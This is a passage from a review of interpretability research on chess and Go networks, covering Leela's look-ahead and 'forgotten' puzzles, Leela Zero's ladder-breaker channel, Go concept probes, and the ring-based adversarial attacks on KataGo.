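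The test used problems by chess composers, who design them to be hard to guess and use positions unlike those in ordinary games. Out of 193,704 problems, 1,895 met the conditions, chiefly that only one move wins. Leela found the first move in slightly more than half of these. It did better on long mates than on short ones, although longer mates should be harder to calculate. Its average win probability was about 40% on the mates it solved, regardless of their length, and about 30% on those it missed. When White was far behind in material, the average fell to zero, even on problems where Leela chose the winning move.

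The result about depth is weak evidence against either look-ahead or search. As p.b. notes, short problems probably have more surprising first moves, which makes them harder to guess. A mate in n also takes 2n − 1 moves, counting both players' moves, so a mate in five or more is longer than the seven moves at which Cruz still found a trace of look-ahead. Leela must choose the first move of those problems in some other way, but this doesn't show how it chooses in shorter ones.

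The win probabilities are better evidence against learned search. A program that had calculated a forced mate would be nearly certain of winning, whatever the material. Jenner replied that these problems may be so hard that Leela often gets the first move right by luck, because p.b. hadn't removed those that a weak network also solves. Later figures from Sandmann and colleagues partly support him. On puzzles filtered much like Jenner's, the value head gave an average win probability of 63.0% where T82 found the right move and 21.6% on a set where it didn't. This gap is much wider than the one p.b. found, but the two sets may differ in other ways, such as material. Jenner and colleagues had also repeated their interventions on the value head with similar results, so information about future moves reaches the value head.

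Another objection is that a network that had only learned the pattern would still need to know whether a rook can reach h4, so patching h4 would harm it too. This is right, so patching can't establish that Leela uses a general algorithm that works through unfamiliar positions. But the objection doesn't count against look-ahead as Jenner defines it. He places Leela somewhere in the middle of a continuous range between memorised patterns and general algorithms. He expects most of its parameters to store knowledge and patterns, and he finds it plausible that only a small part of its strength comes from look-ahead.

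Cruz's results fit that middle position. Reusing one head for the third and fifth moves is more general than memorising each combination separately, but the strong dependence on where pieces land is unlike a general search. Cruz, too, says the experiments can't settle whether T82 plans or matches sophisticated patterns. T82 can hold information about two lines at once, but nobody has yet shown that it compares them.

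In the comments under Jenner's post, p.b. proposed a more decisive experiment, in which a network is trained to choose moves and to predict forced mates, but one type of mate is left out of the prediction examples only. The network could still recognise that mate if it looks ahead, by playing the moves out internally, but not if it relies on patterns.

### Solutions that disappear

Jenner and colleagues studied puzzles that T82 solves, while Sandmann and colleagues asked what happens in the ones it fails. Sandmann's team applied the logit lens after every layer and had the resulting policies play against one another. They first posted the study in August 2025 and have since revised and retitled it.

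| Policy read after | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Input, before any layer | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 |
| Layer 11 | 1117 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
| Layer 14 (full network) | 2268 |

More than half of the total gain comes in the last three layers. T82 often ranks a puzzle's winning first move at the top after some intermediate layer but not at the output. Sandmann and colleagues used filters close to Jenner's to collect 8,648 such "forgotten" puzzles. They kept only puzzles where T82 also finds the player's later moves once the earlier ones have been played. The winning line ends in checkmate in 45.6% of the puzzles.

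A middle layer could get the right answer by accident, because early layers favor captures and 77.9% of the correct moves are captures. But in 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the right move still ranked first after the last layer's attention step, so only the final feed-forward step could have displaced it.

To test whether look-ahead had failed, Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner's three experiments. The third move's target square again had an unusually large effect in the middle and late layers. Probes identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. In one mate in two, T82 gave the right move a probability of only 5.8%. Removing the single attention weight in head L12H12 from the third move's target square to the first's reduced that to 1.0%, so even this small probability depended on look-ahead.

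They also tested whether the intermediate solution needed this connection, using 2,068 puzzles that showed signs of look-ahead and in which the right move ranked first after layer 13. Cutting the one weight displaced the right move from first place in 29.9% of these puzzles, while cutting all the other weights in the head did so in 9.8%. Also cutting the matching weight in a second head raised the figure from 29.9% to 44.4%. Look-ahead was therefore active in many forgotten puzzles and necessary for a good share of the solutions. In the rest, information may have travelled by other routes, or simpler heuristics may have been enough.

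### A preference for safe play

The correct move in a forgotten puzzle usually starts something violent. The winning line involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of cases, and T82 chooses a quiet move instead in 68.3%. To measure this tendency, Sandmann and colleagues calculated how much each layer's policy would change a Stockfish evaluation term c, such as king safety, on average:

Δc = Σ π(m) · [c(after m) − c(before)]

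where π(m) is the probability of move m at that layer. Early and middle layers favour threats against the opponent. Late layers give more weight to the player's own king safety and to reducing the opponent's threats. The paper calls these tendencies "safety priors". They concern chess and not AI safety, so "preference for safe play" is a clearer name.

To test whether this preference causes the forgetting, they steered the activations after layer 13 to give the opponent's threats less weight. They chose the concept, layer and strength on a general set of 10,000 puzzles. The same setting then recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, while random directions of the same size helped far less.

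The recovery rate alone overstates the method's benefit, because it covers only puzzles the network had failed, where results can only improve. On the general set, steering let T82 solve 519 puzzles it had previously failed but made it fail 129 it had previously solved, raising the solve rate from 88.6% to about 92.5%. Sacrifices work more often in puzzles than in ordinary games, so a network more willing to sacrifice might well play worse overall.

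With steering, the network also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before. Steering must therefore do more than stop the last layer from discarding an answer, and may simply make forcing moves more attractive. Sandmann and colleagues checked whether their concepts were just stand-ins for captures, checks and sacrifices. Concepts more closely tied to such moves did steer somewhat better, but steering with the opponent's threats worked better than expected from their tie to these moves. The evidence supports the view that a preference for safe play is a major cause of forgotten puzzles, though nobody has traced how the final layer applies it.

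If the forgotten puzzles had come up in T82's training, the training targets would have favoured the correct move over the safe one. Sandmann and colleagues tested this by running the search that produces those targets on every forgotten puzzle. On average, the search gave 93.1% of its visits to the correct move, and that move came first in 99.4% of puzzles. The search succeeds because the value head evaluates the position much more accurately once the correct move has been played, with its average win probability rising from 21.6% to 75.6%. T82 probably favours the safe move because safe play usually works in ordinary games and the network overgeneralises from them.

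In normal use, search corrects most of these errors. With 800 evaluations, the full engine finds the right first move in 97.8% of forgotten puzzles.

Forgotten puzzles also appear in four other Leela networks of various sizes, but the steering and look-ahead experiments cover only T82. Lin and colleagues attribute BT4's missed mate to too much attention to defence. Their explanation is consistent with these results, but it is based on a single position.

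Researchers have described planning more completely in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) found that the network stores planned moves in separate channels for each direction, extends paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and prunes those that run into obstacles. By strengthening the weights that extend these paths, the researchers got a network trained on 10×10 boards to solve a 40×40 level. Nobody has shown this degree of control over Leela's look-ahead.

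## How Go networks read ladders and judge groups

In problem 8.2, Nanda asked whether interpretability methods could make any progress in understanding a Go program. Some tactical questions in Go have a definite right answer that depends on stones far apart on the board, so researchers can test whether a network has learned a general rule or a set of heuristics that usually work.

### The rules that matter

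Black and White take turns placing a stone on an empty point of a 19×19 grid or passing. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes it from the board. A group with only one liberty is in atari. Two passes in a row end the game. Under the Chinese rules, which *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (2026) uses, each player then counts their own stones plus the empty areas that only their stones border.

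An eye is an empty point that a group encloses. The opponent can play there only if the move captures something, because the new stone would otherwise have no liberties. A group with two eyes is permanently safe, or "alive", because the opponent would have to fill both eyes at once to capture it.

A ladder begins when the attacker puts a stone in atari. The defender extends it and gains a second liberty, the attacker takes one away, and the stones are in atari again. This repeats in a staircase across the board until the defender reaches the edge and loses the stones. If another of the defender's stones, called a ladder breaker, already stands on the path, the fleeing stones can connect to it and escape, so the attacker needs to spot it before starting.

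### One channel for ladder breakers

In 2023 Haoxing Du, then an intern at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, looked for the part of Leela Zero that detects ladder breakers. Du expected Go to demand general algorithms more than chess does, based on intuition about the games rather than measurements of networks. In chess, a pawn on d4 plays a different role from one on e4, and simple tables of each piece's value on each square work reasonably well. Go has one kind of piece and a bigger board, and a player must be able to count the liberties of a group of any shape, anywhere on the board.

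KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, was less suitable to study because its network receives as input some of the information that a study would look for inside it. Wu (2020), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, lists inputs that mark stones with one, two or three liberties, stones that a ladder can capture, and moves that catch the opponent in a ladder. Leela Zero's input contains only the positions of the stones at the last eight time steps and whose turn it is.

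Du generated 50 pairs of boards. Both boards in a pair have the start of the same ladder, with Black attacking and to move, and one also has a breaker. Without the breaker, the policy head gave the move that continues the ladder a probability of 39.7%, averaged on a log scale. With the breaker, it gave 3.4%. Du used only two starting lengths because the network judged shorter and longer starting ladders much less well. Players rarely play a ladder out once they can see how it ends, so Du suspects that long ladders were rare in training.

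To find where this judgement comes from, Du ran the network on the board without a breaker and patched in activations from the board with one. The measure was

effect = (log p(patched) − log p(no breaker)) / (log p(breaker) − log p(no breaker))

where p is the probability of the ladder move. An effect of 100% means that the patched activations account for the whole difference.

Each of the 256 channels in a Leela Zero layer is a 19×19 grid of activations. Patching only channel 118 in the first five layers had an effect of 79.9%, equivalent to cutting the probability of the ladder move from 39.7% to about 5.6%. The next best channel had an effect of 15.7%, equivalent to cutting it to about 27%. The channel 118 patch covered 1,805 of the roughly 3.7 million activations in the outputs of all the layers.

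The judgement also forms about as early as the architecture allows. Each layer contains two convolutions, each of which carries information one point in every direction, so information can travel at most two points per layer. On one of Du's boards, information about the breaker needs at least four layers to reach the ladder move. By layer 4, counting from 0, channel 118 differs sharply between the two boards.

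This speed makes it unlikely that the network follows the ladder move by move. A ladder takes four moves, two by each player, to advance one point diagonally, so one that crosses eight points takes about 32 moves. Five layers are probably too few to follow that many. Checking whether a defender's stone lies along the diagonal would be much quicker, and another of Du's tests fits this explanation. When Du moved one black stone so that the ladder no longer existed, the policy changed completely, but channel 118 stayed almost the same. The channel seems to indicate what would break a ladder, whether or not there is one. Leela Chess Zero's choice of move depends on information about a specific later move, but nobody has shown anything comparable for ladders in Leela Zero.

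Du could explain much less of what happens before and after this bottleneck. Upstream, 154 layer-channel combinations seemed important for forming the signal, but together they recovered only 31.5% of the ladder judgement, compared with 79.9% for the channel itself. Downstream, the effect spreads through most of the network. A full map would have to consider 10,240 layer-channel combinations, whereas the largest circuit then known in a language model came from a network with 156 comparable parts. Du concluded that a full map would be impractical to produce and too large to be very meaningful.

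These results cover only ladders that run from the upper right to the lower left. A convolution applies the same weights at every point, so a detector that works in one part of the board also works elsewhere, but not necessarily when the board is rotated. Naomi Bashkansky and Oliver H, who collaborated on the ladder work, found that the other three directions each appear to have their own similar early indicator, so Leela Zero has apparently learned the same rule separately for each direction.

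### A prediction about passing

Du also made a successful prediction about the network's behaviour. Passing is the only move in Go that doesn't belong to a point on the board, so the network has to store information about it somewhere else. Du found from the policy head's weights that the network uses the top edge of the board.

The policy head first condenses the 256 channels into two grids that both resemble the final move probabilities. The network shifts one grid down a row, which frees the top row for information about passing. The other keeps its normal alignment but also contributes a little to the score for passing, mainly through its third row from the bottom. Du therefore predicted that Leela Zero would be more likely to pass when its preferred moves lay on that row.

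Du constructed such a board and three equivalent versions in other orientations. The policy looked essentially the same on all four, except that the probability of passing was two to three times higher on the board Du had singled out. The positions are artificial and the difference hardly matters in play. But it is unexpected because Go is symmetric, and it would have been hard to find by watching games.

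### Go terms and stone patterns

Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) studied which Go concepts networks represent in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*. They collected 10,000 games with comments by volunteer reviewers, then trained linear probes on two networks to predict whether the comment on a position used a given Go term. One network had learned to imitate human games, and the other was ELF OpenGo, Facebook's open-source program in the style of AlphaGo Zero.

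A probe's score is the chance that it ranks a position whose comment uses the term above one whose comment doesn't, so guessing would score 0.5. In ELF OpenGo, "pincer", an attack on a stone approaching a corner, scored 0.91, while "atari" and "eye" scored 0.73. These lower scores are partly due to the comments, since reviewers often don't mention an obvious atari. When Tomlin and colleagues instead used rules to detect cuts, eyes, ladders and walls on the board, the average score was 0.98. These patterns were easiest to read in early layers, which agrees with Du's result on ladders, and the reviewers' terms were easiest to read in later layers.

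These probes, like McGrath and colleagues', show only correlation. The ordinary word "opponents", which Tomlin and colleagues included as a control, scored 0.89, higher than most of the Go terms. A high score for a word is therefore weak evidence that the network represents the concept behind it.

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game and Let People Learn*, took KataGo's value network and asked which combinations of stones produce its score. They chose ten stones on a board, removed them in every possible combination and recorded v, the log odds that White wins. The contribution of a set of stones S is

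I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(T), summed over every subset T of S

where v(T) is the score when only the stones in T remain out of the ten. For two stones a and b, this is v(a and b) − v(a) − v(b) + v(neither), the part of the score that appears only when both are present. A second version covers effects that need just one stone of a set. After adjustments that favoured simple patterns, more than 90% of the contributions were small, though a board still needed about 100 to 250 of them.

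With guidance from professional players, Zhou and colleagues marked 50 groupings that recur in these patterns and calculated how much each favours White. Some results made sense to the professionals. In one game, adding a certain white stone to a shape lowered White's score, and they agreed that the stone was a wasted move. But a result from another game confused them. One set of three stones counted 1.00 in White's favour, while another set of three, including two of the same stones, counted 1.15 against.

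Researchers can't tell from this method whether such a case is a new insight or an artefact. Taking stones off a board can bring a dead group back to life or create a position that would never occur in a game, and the network's score for such a position may mean little. The sums also match the network's output largely by construction, so a good match doesn't show that the network calculates this way. The professionals were co-authors, and nobody tested whether players improved after seeing the patterns.

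More recent work mostly uses KataGo as a measuring tool. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) uses its evaluations to sort 200,000 positions into winning and losing ones before looking for motifs. *TReC* (2026) compares moves by how similar KataGo's activations are after each. *When Search Teaches Style* (2025) more directly addresses what a network learns from search. It found that small Go networks trained with a search biased towards capturing and rescuing stones came to propose such moves themselves, but its evidence comes from the networks' outputs. No published study seems to have traced a mechanism inside KataGo yet.

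### Groups that form a ring

The best evidence that the rules Go networks learn aren't fully general comes from attacks on KataGo. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent that beat KataGo in more than 97% of games. The attacker lets KataGo surround a small group with a ring of stones, then captures the ring, which KataGo treats as safe until it can no longer be saved. The attacker is otherwise so weak that amateurs beat it. Wu told Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

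KataGo's developers responded by starting some of its training games from ring positions, at first 0.08% of them and later a few tenths of a percent. The retrained network beat the original attacker. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new attackers against this network and two other kinds of defended network. The table shows their results. It also includes a result from the team's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, for the December 2023 network with more search.

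| Network under attack | Search simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, before retraining | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer trained by self-play | 65,536 | 78% |

The two December 2023 rows involve the same attacker, and each of the other rows involves a different one. All of these attackers use a ring, but its size or the stones inside it vary. Humans find the variants about equally easy to handle, but a network that has learned to defend against one often fails against another. This suggests that retraining taught the networks about many particular rings but not the general idea.

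In a later interview, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but that the research problem remains unsolved. KataGo has since released transformer networks. AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports in its announcement *Transformers are here* that these networks misread complicated fights less often. There seems to be no published test of these networks against a newly trained attacker.

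### Counting the same eye twice

Wu proposed an explanation in the discussion under *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, a post about the attack. A convolutional network has to count a large group's liberties by passing partial totals from stone to stone. If the total from the east is 3 and the current stone has one more liberty, the network passes 4 to the west. This works for a line of stones or any branching shape without a loop.

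In a ring of stones, liberty counts passed from stone to stone travel back to where they started, so the same liberties are counted more than once. If the ring has three liberties, each one reaches a given stone from both directions, which already makes six, and further trips round the ring add more. To avoid this, the network would have to keep track of which liberties it had already counted, which is harder to learn. Wu estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur in fewer than 0.1% of games, so training rarely penalises the simpler method.

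Wu's main evidence is that editing the position to break the ring removes the misjudgement, even if the group inside remains surrounded. Wu was more than 70% confident that the explanation is broadly right. The independent programs Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo misjudge the same positions badly.

The transformer result is evidence against part of this account. Attention links distant points directly, so a transformer doesn't need to pass totals between neighbours. Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutions aren't the cause. But a transformer could still learn the simpler method, because it sees just as few rings in self-play. Wu had said beforehand that transformers might or might not have the same weakness.

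The same error could affect eye counts, and in a reply to Du's study, Wu advised researchers to start with eyes. Liberties are messier because expert players care about how many moves a capture would really take. A group with two liberties may take three moves to capture if the opponent must first make a connection. Even a greatly inflated liberty count doesn't always make a group safe, whereas a group with two eyes is alive whatever surrounds it. If the network counts one eye twice, it should therefore predict confidently that the ring is safe.

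KataGo's inputs are another reason to start with eyes. The network is given the correct liberty count for any group with three liberties or fewer, so a simple miscount can't easily explain an error that persists once a ring is down to three.

In the interview, Wu also mentions that networks may rely on a rule of thumb that an eye is false (it won't last) if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonal to it. This rule also fails for rings, but it makes a living ring look dead. The attack depends on a vulnerable ring looking alive, so double counting explains it better.

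A direct test would use pairs of boards that differ only in whether the ring is closed, with one real eye in each. Researchers could train a probe on ordinary groups to count eyes, then apply it to the ring's stones after every layer. If Wu is right, the count should settle at one on the broken ring and rise to two or more on the closed one, with the rise coming later for larger rings. At two points per layer, a signal needs about 12 layers to go round a ring of 24 stones in Leela Zero. The timing would be less clear in KataGo, where some layers also pool information from the whole board, but its network predicts who will own each point, so researchers could read its prediction of the ring's survival directly.

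Patching would then show whether the count matters. Replacing the inflated count with the one from the broken ring should make the network evaluate the ring as in danger. If the count stays at one while the network still evaluates the ring as safe, double-counted eyes can't be the reason. In 2023, Du thought a rough explanation of the attack was probably not hard to find, but a Redwood group studying a related liberty-counting problem made little progress.
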